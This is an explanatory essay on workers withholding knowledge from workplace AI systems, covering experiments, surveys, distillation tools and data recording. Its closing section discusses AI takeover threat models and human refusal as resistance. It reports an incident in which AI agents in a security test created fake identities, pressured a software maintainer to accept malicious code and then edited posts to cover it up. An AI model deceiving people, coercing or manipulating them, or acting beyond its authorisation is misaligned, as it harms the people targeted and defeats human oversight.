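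In the model, individual ownership of records stops workers from hiding what they know. If a worker and the firm fail to agree in the second year, she leaves and takes her records, so the firm cannot use them against her. But it can still use her colleagues' records. If three people know much the same things, the AI works equally well without any one person's data, so she gains no bargaining power by threatening to withdraw hers.

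The table continues the example with three workers who reveal everything. The AI can produce 40 in each job in one case and 120 in the other, which is more than any of the workers can produce.

| Who controls the records | Second-year wage if the AI produces 40 | Second-year wage if the AI produces 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because there is no AI | 50 | 50 |
| The firm | 30 | 0 |
| Each worker separately | 30 | 0 |
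| All the workers together | 50 | 60 |

When each worker owns her own records, she earns no more than if the firm owned them all. First-year wages stay at 50, so all three workers are worse off than without the AI. This would be true even if each worker could claim the whole gain from her employment instead of half. Wages can also fall when each person's records add something different. Suppose each worker's records raise what the AI can produce by 10. If one worker withdraws hers, the AI can still produce 20, so she earns 40. Each worker who sells her records lowers what each colleague can earn by 5.

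Collective ownership avoids this because the workers bargain as one union. If the union and the firm fail to agree, the firm loses all its workers and their records, leaving it with neither staff nor an AI. The union can therefore claim half of everything the firm produces in the second year, including any gain from the AI. No worker has a reason to hide what she knows, because revealing it no longer strengthens the firm against her or her colleagues.

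A real union would have more trouble. The most skilled workers' records would probably be worth more, so members could quarrel over how to divide the money. The union would also need to stop members from making private deals, much as the union at Wisconsin Motor fined those who exceeded its quota. Cullen and colleagues add that workers may struggle to establish a legal claim to data they created with the employer's equipment and intellectual property. They cite a partial success in 2023, when the American actors' union won contract terms that barred studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent.

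Withdrawing data may be difficult even for a worker who clearly owns it. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) points out that a company's AI resources mix what workers know with company data and obligations to clients, and that the workers' expertise can remain usable after they leave. A threat to withdraw data is weak if the company cannot remove the data, or can plausibly claim that it cannot.

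### Sharing with colleagues or with an AI

Participants in the economists' $10 experiment made decisions about survey answers. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked people to share knowledge closer to their own jobs. In June and July 2026, they recruited 61 professionals in human resources, marketing, sales and management, and paid each of them $10 for a study of about an hour.

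Each participant worked through a simulated case from their own field. The human resources staff handled a private complaint about a manager from an employee who did not want it on file. The marketers used conflicting evidence to decide whether to continue a campaign. The salespeople negotiated with a customer who wanted a larger discount than they could approve. The managers rated an employee whose poor results were partly their own fault.

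Participants wrote down what they would do and why, then answered questions from two simulated colleagues, played by an AI model. The model turned all this into about 15 short points, which participants could correct or delete. They then decided whether to allow their material into a company repository. The researchers had randomly assigned them to two groups. One group's material would go to human professionals, and the other's to AI systems.

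Participants then made the same decision about a repository that the researchers described as real. The table shows the share of each group that agreed to release something to each repository, and what they released to the second.

| What participants released | For reuse by AI | For reuse by people |
|---|---|---|
| Anything, to the company repository | 76.7% (23 of 30) | 96.8% (30 of 31) |
| Anything, to the repository described as real | 60.0% (18 of 30) | 90.3% (28 of 31) |
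| Their written reasoning, to the second repository | 43.3% | 83.9% |
| Their solution to the task, to the second repository | 40.0% | 77.4% |

The first difference is fragile because it depends on seven refusals in one group and one in the other. If one of the seven had agreed, the difference would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The second difference, twelve refusals against three, is more convincing, and it came from a decision that participants had reason to think would have consequences.

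People who agreed to release something for the company repository held back much the same things whether the recipient was human or an AI. They released their conversations with the simulated colleagues least often, at 65 percent in the AI group and 63 percent in the human group. Some thought the conversations were too personal, or worried that others would take them out of context. Only about a quarter of participants in each group had deleted any of the points the AI model extracted.

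The two groups gave different reasons for their decisions. About half of those sharing with people mentioned the benefit to others, and one salesperson saw "no reason to gatekeep my sales tactics". Only about a quarter of those sharing with AI mentioned this. Five people in the AI group worried about being replaced, compared with one in the human group. The AI group also rated the risk of losing the influence that came from their expertise at 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.10 in the human group.

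Participants in the AI group expected to become more willing to share if they received credit or could later correct or withdraw their contributions, and both effects were stronger than in the human group. Payment increased willingness by about the same amount in both groups. Several people in the AI group also wanted a guarantee that nobody would use their contributions to replace them. An employer could easily offer this guarantee, but workers would again have to decide whether to believe it.

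Participants wrote down what they knew before they decided whether to share it, and most had not realised that the study was about sharing knowledge with AI. Song and colleagues therefore measured whether people would release knowledge that a system had already extracted, not whether they would have revealed less if they had known beforehand. The worker in the economists' model hides her knowledge earlier, while doing the job. The written explanations averaged only about 60 words, so they probably contained only a small part of what an experienced manager knows about rating staff.

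### Hiding knowledge from colleagues

Psychologists and management researchers have studied a related behaviour called knowledge hiding, which means deliberately concealing knowledge that someone else has asked for. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *When robot knocks, knowledge locks*, describe three ways to do it. An employee can give false information or promise an answer that never comes. She can play dumb, which Scott would call feigned ignorance. She can also refuse and give a reason, such as a confidentiality rule.

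In their survey of 311 employees in China, people who saw AI as a greater threat to their jobs reported more knowledge hiding. The link was weaker among people who felt they fitted in well with their organisation. Li, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *From Synergy to Strain*, surveyed 348 employees of knowledge-intensive Chinese companies in three rounds. Those who worked more closely with AI felt less secure in their jobs, and those who felt less secure hid more knowledge. Employees who trusted AI felt less threatened by working with it.

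Both studies rely on what employees said about themselves. People may not admit to hiding knowledge, and those who are generally anxious or unhappy at work may report more insecurity and more hiding without one causing the other. Separate survey rounds reduce the problem but do not remove it. HR Reporter's *Employees reacting to AI with 'knowledge hiding,' job insecurity* relays still weaker evidence, a survey in which the digital transformation vendor Adaptavist found that a third of employees were stockpiling their expertise in case AI replaced them.

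Hiding knowledge from colleagues may also do little to keep it from an AI. It helps if the conversation would have been recorded, but an employee who plays dumb with her colleagues may still leave a full record of her work on the company's systems. Hiding knowledge also makes colleagues less likely to trust one another, and they would need that trust to withhold knowledge together or bargain over it as a group.

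### Employers who do not have to ask

In both experiments, the researchers asked permission, and people could refuse without risking their jobs or losing more than a small bonus. Song and colleagues note that participants may have been more willing than usual to share because they saw it as part of a paid study. Real employers may require employees to share what they know, or may record it automatically. In a 2024 OECD survey that Cullen and colleagues cite, about 90 percent of American firms said they monitored their workers in some way. Three quarters collected data by doing so, and nine in ten of those did not let workers opt out. American law generally gives employees no rights over this data.

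Workers still keep some of what they know off their employers' systems. In the September draft, 59 percent of participants said their private messages contained information relevant to their work, and 60 percent said the same about what they had typed into AI tools on personal accounts. An employee could move more of her work to private messages and personal accounts, but she would still have to do much of her job where the company can record it.

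Unlike participants in the two experiments, a worker whose employer orders her to document her work for an AI cannot simply decline. But she can write down the obvious steps and leave out the judgment that makes them work. Neither experiment tested how often people would do this or whether an employer would notice.

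## Colleague Skill and the tools made to defeat it

In the spring of 2026 Koki Xu, an AI product manager in Beijing, published a program that removes the most useful knowledge from documents that employees write for an AI. She was responding to Chinese technology companies that wanted such documents from their staff. Colleague Skill, another new program, could write the documents from an employee's old messages and files, even without the employee's help.

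### From chat logs to instructions

Managers at these companies had increasingly asked staff to document how they worked so that AI agents could do the same tasks. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by itself, such as reviewing code or writing a weekly report. A company can adapt one to a particular job by giving it a "skill", a folder of written instructions and examples that the agent reads when they are relevant to a task.

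The Insider's *Китайских работников IT-сферы массово заставляют тренировать собственных ИИ-заменителей*, a Russian summary of an MIT Technology Review article, mentions a developer who felt reduced to a set of modules after documenting their work. It also quotes Hancheng Cao, who worked with Song on the experiment about sharing knowledge with AI. Cao thought companies gained the instructions and also learned which parts of a job they could standardise and which still needed a person's judgment. Taylor had sought similar knowledge through his time studies.

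Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old researcher at an AI laboratory in Shanghai, built the program Colleague Skill in late March. Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026) reports that within days it had nearly 15,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Accounts of his motive differ. Caixin reports that he wanted to preserve his team's memory and felt uncomfortable when others used the program to replace colleagues. The Insider reports that he told a Chinese newspaper he had meant it as a provocation, in response to layoffs blamed on AI and to companies that asked employees to automate themselves.

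*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the program works. The user names a person and supplies material about them, such as chat logs, emails, screenshots, design documents and comments on other people's code. A language model then extracts how the person works, including their procedures, standards and rules of thumb, and how they communicate, including their tone and how they handle disagreement. The program writes each set of findings into a text file that people can read and edit, and combines the two into a skill for the agent.

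For example, an engineer's old review comments might show that she always checks first whether a program verifies its users and their input, then looks at minor issues. The agent would then review code in the same order. If the agent gets something wrong, a user can type a correction such as "he would not say that", and the program updates the skill and keeps the old version. Somebody still has to know the person or the work well enough to notice the mistake.

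### Correct but useless

Xu's "anti-distillation" tool appeared within a week of Colleague Skill becoming popular, according to Caixin. Distillation here means turning a person's way of working into reusable instructions. Xu, writing as kokimemo, claimed in *Anti-distill Skill* that all major technology firms now required employees to contribute skills, which is probably an exaggeration.

Her tool takes a skill file that the employee has already written, rates how replaceable each section is, and swaps the valuable knowledge for professional language that is technically correct but of no practical use. It produces two files, one to submit to the company and a private one that keeps the removed knowledge. Open Skill Index's *Anti-Distill Skill Sanitizer*, a third-party guide, gives examples from software work, which the table paraphrases.

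| What the employee wrote | What the company receives |
|---|---|
| Before releasing software, ask Wang Fang, who controls the unwritten calendar of Friday release bans | Releases follow the team's process |
| Restart one program on the test system before a load test, or the results will be wrong | Check the test system before load testing |
| Allow only 200 requests a second while switching servers, because the script fails when there are too many connections | Manage traffic carefully during the switch |
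| Reject any change that stores temporary data without an expiry time | Follow team conventions for temporary data |

The employee stated each point in a sentence, so none of this is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, but an outsider could spend weeks discovering that the test system needed a restart. The replacement text is also safer for her than a lie, because nobody can prove that "manage traffic carefully" is false. If she had written that the script could handle 2,000 requests a second, the first failure would have exposed her.

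The user can choose how much of the core knowledge to leave in the submission. Xu recommends leaving about 80 percent if the company reviews submissions thoroughly, 60 percent for most purposes, and 40 percent if it only checks that employees have submitted something. Caixin also describes a gentler tool, keep-a-hand.skill, which helps workers hand over standard procedures while keeping back skills that are harder to replace, such as critical judgment.

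### Whether the tools work

The evidence that Colleague Skill can replace a colleague is thin. Amber Li, an engineer in Shanghai who tried it as an experiment, found the result surprisingly accurate, according to The Insider. It even copied punctuation habits, but an agent can reproduce a colleague's recognisable style and still do the job badly. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that a skill faithfully reproduces a person. Their public gallery held 215 skills from 165 contributors by 28 May, and they caution that such counts do not measure how well the skills perform. MIT Technology Review found that workplace agents still needed constant supervision and often failed, although agents have been improving quickly.

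Xu's tool has no better evidence behind it. Her post gives the three percentages without any measurements to support them, and the guide only shows examples. Even measured percentages would not mean much, because one missing sentence can matter more than the rest of a file. A skill could keep nine of ten instructions for switching servers and still cause a crash if it left out the limit on requests. Some of what the tool removes may also be advice that an agent could find in any textbook, unlike the mention of Wang Fang.

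A fair test would give the same agent the same tasks three times: with the original file, with the rewritten file and with no file. If the rewritten file helped no more than having none, the tool would have worked. An employer without the original could still run part of this test by trying the submitted file on old tasks whose correct results it knew, and could repeat this for every employee with little effort. The French tobacco monopoly would have needed an overworked engineer to check a mechanic's instructions this way. But if the file proved useless, the employer still could not tell whether the employee had deliberately removed the useful knowledge or simply wrote vague documents.

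The tool also creates a risk, because the employee has to write a complete account of what she knows and give it to an AI agent. If she does this on a work computer or through a company account, her employer may end up with the original.

Many people liked the idea. Caixin counted more than 4 million views for the tool, and The Insider reported more than 5 million likes for a video about it, so the two must have counted different things. Neither number measures how many employees submitted a rewritten file.

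The workers Caixin describes mostly complied. A software engineer at a cloud company in Seattle said their team's experience had gone into skills for reviewing code. Xu Kejia, a Stanford student, took an internship writing animation scripts at a Chinese technology company and found that her real task was to teach an AI to write with a human feel, which often took longer than writing the scripts herself. She did the work, though she observed that people who train AI might make themselves obsolete.

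### What surveys count as sabotage

Surveys suggest that many employees hold back, but the most striking figures come from companies that sell workplace technology. Adaptavist reported that 35 percent of employees keep knowledge to themselves. Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, found that 29 percent admitted sabotaging their company's AI strategy.

Sabotaging an AI strategy is much broader than withholding practical knowledge. An employee who refuses to use the company's chatbot, or prefers an unapproved one, might well answer yes to Writer's survey question, but she may have told her employer everything she knows about her job. Writer's 29 percent therefore does not measure how many people hide what they know. Adaptavist's figure is more relevant, but people can keep knowledge to themselves because they are busy or nobody asked.

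One manufacturing worker, however, reported seeing no coordinated refusal to document work. This is compatible with the surveys, since people can each leave out a few things without coordinating, and their colleagues might not notice. The experiment with 61 professionals is better evidence about motives. They were less willing to let AI reuse their knowledge than to let other people reuse it, but they were not observed at their own jobs.

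### What old messages give away

Xu's tool changes only the document that the employee hands over. *CounterPersona* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an employer who still has her emails and chats can make a new skill from them. If she once told a new colleague to restart a program before a load test, Colleague Skill might find the advice in her messages, so she could have kept it secret only by withholding it years before she had any reason to.

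Wang and colleagues propose a defence for people who cannot alter or delete their old records. Their program has a language model classify a person on 16 traits, such as orderliness, politeness and assertiveness, and then reverses each one. It works out which of the reversed traits could plausibly appear together and writes a small number of new messages that display them. An orderly, blunt engineer would look disorganised and tactful. When an employer distilled an archive that included these messages, the resulting skill would imitate the engineer poorly.

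They report strong results with several datasets and AI models. But they aimed to make the skill less like the person, which may not make an agent worse at the job. An employer who wants to know how to switch servers safely does not care whether the engineer was tactful, and her old message about the request limit would still be there. In a real workplace, colleagues would also receive the new messages and might wonder why she had changed.

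People can reveal much of what they know without explaining it. *The Relic Condition* (2026) argues that academics do this in their publications, which show how they define a problem and what evidence they accept, even if they rarely state these habits as rules. It uses the sociologist Harry Collins's term "relational tacit knowledge" for things that people could put into words but have had no reason to. Collins distinguishes this from bodily skill and from knowledge that exists in a community's shared practices, which are much harder to recover from one person's writing. An engineer's chat logs probably reveal a lot of relational tacit knowledge, but little of the kind of bodily skill a tobacco mechanic had.

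The best evidence that recordings can pass on skill comes from customer support. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* cites a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of more than 5,000 support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant trained on conversations by its successful agents. Productivity rose by 15 percent on average, and the least experienced and least skilled workers gained most. But people still did the job, with the assistant's help.

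### Meta records clicks and keystrokes

In April 2026 Meta went further than collecting messages and began the Model Capability Initiative, a programme that recorded employees' mouse clicks, typing and screens to train AI agents. Caixin reports that Meta started recording before it announced the programme on 22 April, and that employees could not opt out. The recording covered their use of outside sites such as Google, LinkedIn and Wikipedia, according to a CNBC report that Ekelhart and his co-authors cite. By June the software was in use across Meta's workforce, according to the Japanese article *自分の仕事を教えたら不要になる AIが人間を“蒸留”する時代* (クラウド Watch, 2026).

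Meta was cutting jobs at the time, and some employees called the programme an "employee data extraction factory". They objected partly because of privacy, but they could also see that recordings of how they worked might help Meta manage with fewer staff.

Suppose a purchasing clerk has learned that one supplier tends to bill twice for the same delivery. She never mentions it, but she always opens last month's invoices before approving a new one from that supplier. A recording captures the order in which she opens the files, the invoices she rejects and how long she takes. An AI could not tell what she was looking for from one invoice, but after several hundred it might learn to compare the delivery numbers, much as the two doctors who watched their colleague diagnose syphilis eventually worked out what he was noticing.

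The recording would miss anything that left no trace on her computer. She might know from a phone call that the supplier had a new bookkeeper, or look at an odd invoice and rightly decide to ignore it. A rare problem might also not occur while Meta's software was running. A worker who stays silent can therefore withhold her reasons and her knowledge of unusual cases more effectively than her knowledge of routine work.

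Workers could try to mislead the software, as machinists did when they added needless movements during a time study. Machinists had to keep this up only while the observer was there, but an office worker would have to do it all day while the software recorded her, and she would get less work done.

### Why contributions are hard to take back

Some employees may change their minds after sharing what they know, or want to take it with them when they leave. Ekelhart and his co-authors explain why withdrawing the knowledge or taking it along becomes harder as a company processes it. They follow a support worker who sees an AI assistant give a customer an unsuitable answer and replaces it with an approved exception for people in financial hardship.

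At first the company has a log entry with both answers and the worker's name. It could find and delete the entry, provided it had kept track of any copies. A quality team then turns the correction into a model example, which the assistant can look up in similar cases. The company could still delete this example, but deciding which part belongs to the worker is harder, because the example may now combine her judgment with a client's details and the company's own policy.

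Next, the company uses the two answers to train the model to prefer the second. Training adjusts the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine its responses. Her correction changes many of these numbers slightly, and thousands of other examples change them too. No particular part of the model contains her contribution, so nobody can simply remove it.

The company could retrain the model without her data, but retraining is expensive and requires a clean copy of all the other data. Approximate "unlearning" methods try to remove the effect of particular data more cheaply, but they can damage the model's other abilities, and it is hard to check whether they have worked. Some companies put what they learn from staff into an adapter, a small add-on to the main model. They can delete the whole adapter but can't remove one worker's contribution from it.

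Finally, the company may use the trained model to produce examples for a newer one. The newer model can then handle hardship cases without being trained directly on her correction. A promise to delete logs after ninety days would not help her if the company had trained a model on them before then.

Ekelhart and his co-authors recommend that companies record who contributed each item when they first store it, and track every later use. This would let a departing worker see what she had contributed and perhaps take some of it with her, but it would not extract her judgment from a trained model. Her right under European data protection law to take her data elsewhere, known as data portability, covers only personal data she supplied herself, not what a system has inferred from it.

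When the occupiers expelled German railwaymen from the Ruhr in 1923, the men took their knowledge of the stations with them. The support worker also keeps her skill when she leaves, but her employer keeps a system that has learned from it. That system may become outdated as customers and policies change, and the employer will then need someone else to correct it. Workers who don't want to contribute may have to stop using the assistant, which is hard if their employer has organised the job around it.

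### AI in the Chinese courts

Chinese courts have given workers some protection against employers who cite AI as a reason to dismiss them. Caixin reports that a Hangzhou court ruled against a company that had cited AI to justify a worker's 40 percent pay cut and dismissal, and awarded the worker 261,000 yuan, or about $38,300. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract in some cases when circumstances have changed significantly. Shan Qidi, a lawyer quoted by Caixin, argues that a company's own decision to adopt AI does not count as such a change.

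Such rulings make replacing people more expensive, so employees may have less to fear from documenting their work. But the rulings do not stop a company from using what it has learned or from leaving a job unfilled when someone resigns. Another lawyer, Song Xiaoran, told Caixin that training AI on employees' data goes beyond normal personnel management and requires their explicit consent. Koki Xu, who studied law, thinks a company may be able to claim work messages as its property, but not a record of an employee's personality and judgment.

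Even an employee with a good legal claim would struggle to prove that a company had trained a model on her data. Li Yao, a former video editor, could at least recognise what had been copied. After she resigned, she discovered that her old employer was using an AI copy of her voice in its advertisements. She now spends evenings searching for these videos and reporting them, but new ones quickly replace those that are taken down.

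## An AI that has taken control but still needs people

Nobody has had to decide whether to work for an AI that had taken control of a country or an economy. Today, people still run the companies that train AI on their employees' work, and an employee who objects can sue, resign or vote for a government that will restrain those companies. People might lose all these remedies under an AI, but they could still withhold what they knew as long as it depended on their work. Discussion of this possibility relies on arguments, forecasts and a few incidents with today's systems, and people who have thought about it disagree about almost every step of the argument.

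### Why killing everyone could doom the AI

Some writers expect a hostile AI to kill everyone. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, wrote that losing a conflict with such an AI might look like everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, replies that an AI that did this in a world like today's would probably doom itself too.

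AI systems run on chips in data centres, which draw electricity from the grid. People operate the power plants, and make and install replacements for parts that break. The chips last about five to seven years, according to the post, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Each step depends on a few firms in different places, whose engineers carry much of the know-how in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship. If these people died, the AI would run only until something broke that it could not fix.

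The post considers several objections. An AI might work out how to do everything itself, but it could not be sure without trying, so killing everyone first would mean gambling on skills it had never used. Robots with hands as good as ours would not be enough, since most people have good hands and still have to learn a trade. The AI could practise beforehand, but people would notice it running its own chip factory much more easily than they would notice it hiding its intentions. The argument fails if the AI does not care whether it survives, but an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power.

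The most important objection to withholding knowledge as resistance is that an AI could enslave the experts, or persuade them to work for it, until it had learned their skills. The post accepts that this is possible and argues only that winning over all the necessary people, scattered across the world, would be much harder than winning over a small group the AI chose.

One commenter complained that the post never tries to "think from the AI's perspective" and so misses obvious ways around the difficulties. Readers of the copy on the forum LessWrong, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, suggested that a capable AI would foresee the problem and wait. They said it could bargain, keep a fraction of today's workforce in their jobs, perhaps for generations, or find a simpler way to make chips. Another reader worried more about a cruder system that would do enormous damage without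 thinking ahead, then need maintenance when nobody was left to provide it.

The commenters are probably right that a system able to defeat humanity would realise it needed electricity. The post makes a more convincing case that such a system would have a reason to keep people alive. Yudkowsky seems to accept part of this, since The Spectator reports that he and his co-author Nate Soares think a new superintelligence would probably need people at first, and might manipulate them. People could then withhold what it needed, but manipulation might keep them from doing so.

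### How much work still needs people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. It would have to run the mines, chip factories and power plants, and the robots that maintained them. In January 2026 she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She added that AIs might take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

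Cotra discussed her forecast with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 percent. He thought an AI could run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. Cotra asked whether a thousand unskilled people might be enough. Lee thought it would take tens of millions, because machines can often do 99 percent of a job but a person has to be on site for the rest, such as at a particular mine in Chile or in a crawl space where a cable needs connecting. Cotra also guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. Neither had done a count, and Cotra said she would like someone to map the whole process.

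Robots have begun to do some of this work. According to SemiAnalysis' *Robotics Levels of Autonomy*, by 2025 parcel centres had adopted robots that pick up and place goods, and robots that inspect sites such as refineries were in early production. Handling objects is harder. The roboticist Rodney Brooks traces the difficulty to a robot arm of 1961. Lee thinks today's robot hands are far worse than human ones, and doubts that robots will soon be durable and cheap to repair. Cotra suspects poor control software is the bigger problem. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots much more useful.

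In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes measuring dependence by how much a sector's output would fall if no human worked in it. She puts the figure at 100 percent for every major sector today, because even a modern farm would produce nothing if its machines had no operators. But that figure assumes everyone stops working, and an AI would try to keep some people working.

### What people would need in order to refuse

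An engineer who wanted to withhold her knowledge from an AI would have to know she was working for one. She would also have to value refusing more than any pay or safety it offered, expect that enough of her colleagues would also refuse, and avoid being caught.

An electrician who repaired the cooling at a server site might never find out that she was serving an AI, because the customer and the fault would look ordinary. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky suggests that AIs could recruit human allies to buy property and rent servers for them. On paper, everything would belong to people. AIs might also appear to do a company's work while using its servers for their own purposes.

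In July 2026 an AI agent did hide behind invented people, but its target turned it down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was giving agents hacking challenges on a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published that August, lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

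In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered returning under another name. The maintainer refused to approve it.

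AISI is not sure the agent knew it was dealing with real people, and notes that the test conditions partly enabled what it did. Some agents had received faulty instructions that made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means. But AISI warns that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on people being vigilant.

The maintainer could reject the code without knowing that an AI had written it, because the code itself was suspicious. Most of what an AI in control would need, such as a repaired transformer, would look the same whoever had ordered it. The maintainer also had the power to block the change, whereas an AI could call another electrician if the first one refused.

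People who had the practical knowledge might still decide to cooperate. Karnofsky expects AIs to use deception and threats, but also sincere promises, such as better treatment for their helpers once the AIs were in charge. In 2002 Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and had up to two hours of online chat to persuade each volunteer to let him out. At least two did, The Spectator reports, even though he had nothing valuable to offer and they had been told that the "AI" was dangerous. They risked nothing by losing the game, so this is weak evidence about what an engineer would do. But an AI that controlled the economy would have far more to offer. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* argues that such an AI might not need to coerce anyone, since people already work hard to build data centres and supply them with power.

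Lee hopes that people would not put up with taking orders through an earpiece. But most workers in occupied Europe submitted to German control when they faced deportation or death, although some worked slowly. A friendly government paid the railwaymen who walked out in the Ruhr, but people living under an AI that controlled the whole economy would have no such support.

Refusing could also harm people the refusers cared about. An operator who cut off an AI's electricity might cut off a hospital too. MIRI, an institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, notes in its essay *Takeover Not Required* that a 29-hour blackout in 2003 may have killed as many as 90 people in the United States, and that some 700 died when the Texas grid failed in 2021. Going without AI would also do more harm as people came to rely on it. In the essay's example, a hospital saves 200 patients a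 week with AI and used to save 100 without it, so 100 more patients would die each week if it gave AI up.

Even someone willing to accept these consequences has little reason to refuse if she expects everyone else to keep working. According to the essay, people would be unlikely to agree on a shutdown, because no authority has the trust of all political camps, let alone all the major powers. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and the tribute became a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights.

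Adam Elkus puts more weight on how badly people follow orders. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), he compares an AI mastermind to Vladimir Putin, who planned the invasion of Ukraine in isolation and relied on subordinates who told him what he wanted to hear. Elkus also mentions that Uber and Lyft drivers colluded to make the companies' software raise prices. He admits that such examples do not decisively refute stories of AI takeover.

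One of his examples also suggests that organised refusal would be difficult. American health authorities could not get everyone to wear a mask during the Covid-19 pandemic, and a resistance movement would have to ask much more of power engineers. Joining in was easier for the drivers because each of them could earn more by doing so, whereas an engineer who refused to work would lose her pay.

She could avoid some of the risk by withholding her knowledge quietly, as long as the AI could not tell this apart from real difficulty. *The Silicon Leash*, a blog post arguing that a superintelligence would depend on human chipmakers for at least 10 to 20 years, claims that nobody can extract tacit knowledge from people who do not cooperate, even with complete surveillance. It compares TSMC in Taiwan with Samsung in South Korea, two chipmakers that use the same advanced machines and have similar research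 budgets. It reports that more than 90 percent of TSMC's chips of one advanced type worked in 2025, compared with about half of Samsung's. These figures are probably rough, since chipmakers rarely publish them. But if half a factory's chips can fail without anyone holding back, engineers who deliberately let a few more fail would have a good excuse.

An AI in control would know much more about Samsung's rival than Samsung does, because it could compare both companies' records and watch both sets of engineers. It could test the engineers on old problems, as Taylor's foreman tested inspectors. It could also learn from their decisions about which batches of chips to reject, as it might from a purchasing clerk's invoices. Like Stalin's government, it might punish people without waiting for proof.

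### How many people would have to refuse

A calculation with invented numbers shows how most experts could refuse to help an AI and still fail to stop it. Suppose that making and running the AI's computers has twenty essential stages, each needing one willing expert. Each expert refuses with a probability of 0.9, whatever the others do. If each stage has n experts, the chance that all the experts for a given stage refuse is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that the AI finds at least one willing expert for every stage is (1 − 0.9ⁿ)²⁰. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a refusal probability of 0.99.

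| Experts at each stage | Chance of staffing every stage if 90% tend to refuse | Chance if 99% tend to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0002 | almost 0 |
| 30 | 0.42 | almost 0 |
| 50 | 0.90 | almost 0 |
| 100 | 0.9995 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | almost 1 | 0.999 |

With 10 experts at each of the twenty stages, the AI will almost certainly find at least one stage where everyone refuses. With 100 at each, it will almost certainly staff every stage, even though about 1,800 of the 2,000 experts refuse. If only one expert in a hundred would help, rather than one in ten, the AI would need about ten times as many experts to choose from.

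Real experts would not decide independently, and organising could help them a great deal. Suppose the 100 experts at one stage form a union that has a 0.9 chance of keeping every member from working, while everyone else still decides alone. The AI needs experts at every stage, so its chance of staffing all twenty falls from 0.9995 to about 0.1.

Organised people can also give in together. If all the experts at every stage followed a single leader, and that leader had a 0.9 chance of refusing, the AI would have a 0.1 chance of success however many experts there were. That is much worse for the AI than facing 100 independent experts at each stage, but much better than facing 10. The AI could also direct its threats or bribes at the leader.

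Coercion could quickly undo the advantage of having few experts. If threats lowered the probability of refusal from 0.9 to 0.5, the AI's chance with 10 experts at each stage would rise from 0.0002 to 0.98. The AI could also study each person closely. Karnofsky estimates that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the computing power that had trained it to run several hundred million copies for a year. If 1 percent of 200 million copies worked on recruitment, there would be 10,000 copies looking for the right offer or threat for each of the 200 experts. Most of those copies would add little, but the experts could not expect the AI to be too busy to deal with them.

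One willing expert might not be enough, however, because factories and power plants need several shifts. If each of the twenty stages has 100 experts who refuse with a probability of 0.9, the AI's chance of staffing every stage is 0.9995 when it needs one expert at each, 0.62 when it needs five, and about 6 in a million when it needs ten. About ten experts at a typical stage would be willing, but some stages would almost certainly have fewer. Much therefore depends on how poor a service the AI could accept. In 1981 the FAA kept air traffic moving with about half its controllers by accepting fewer flights. An AI could also ask its willing experts to train others, and any expert who taught the AI her job would make her colleagues' silence less valuable, as in the economists' model of overlapping knowledge.

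People could also turn up for work but do it badly. If each of the twenty stages spoiled 10 percent of what it received, only 12 percent of the material would come through intact (0.9²⁰). Chipmaking is partly like this, because a mistake at any of many steps can ruin a chip. If each stage instead worked 10 percent more slowly, the chain would lose only 10 percent of its output. Careless work at every stage could therefore reduce output far more than slow work would, though it would also leave faulty chips for the AI to examine.

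### Hours for the grid, years for chips

Refusal would stop an AI only if something essential failed before the AI could replace the people who refused. Otherwise, refusal would only delay it.

If grid operators refused to cooperate, the effects would begin within hours or days. Electricity supply has to match demand from moment to moment, and operators constantly adjust it as power plants fail or the weather changes. Data centres have backup generators, but somebody has to deliver their fuel. An AI without electricity could not train new operators, direct robots or threaten anyone, so even a short blackout could defeat it if it had no electricity anywhere.

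The AI could prepare for this by storing fuel or building its own solar plants. It could also cut off power to whole cities and have the few operators willing to help it keep a handful of power plants running for its own use. In one thought experiment, an AI as clever as a great mathematician survives on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots, which scavenge parts to build more of the same. Sceptics reply that the robots and panels would soon break down without the industries that made them. Whether such an AI could survive depends on how well robots could repair one another, and today's robots still rely on people for repairs.

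Chipmakers could do more lasting harm, but the harm would take years. They could immediately stop an AI from adding computers, but it would keep the ones it had. The next table assumes that no new chips arrive and that every chip lasts exactly six years, which is within the range AI Impacts gives.

| Years without new chips | Chips still working if the AI had installed the same number every year | Chips still working if it had installed twice as many each year |
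|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 98% |
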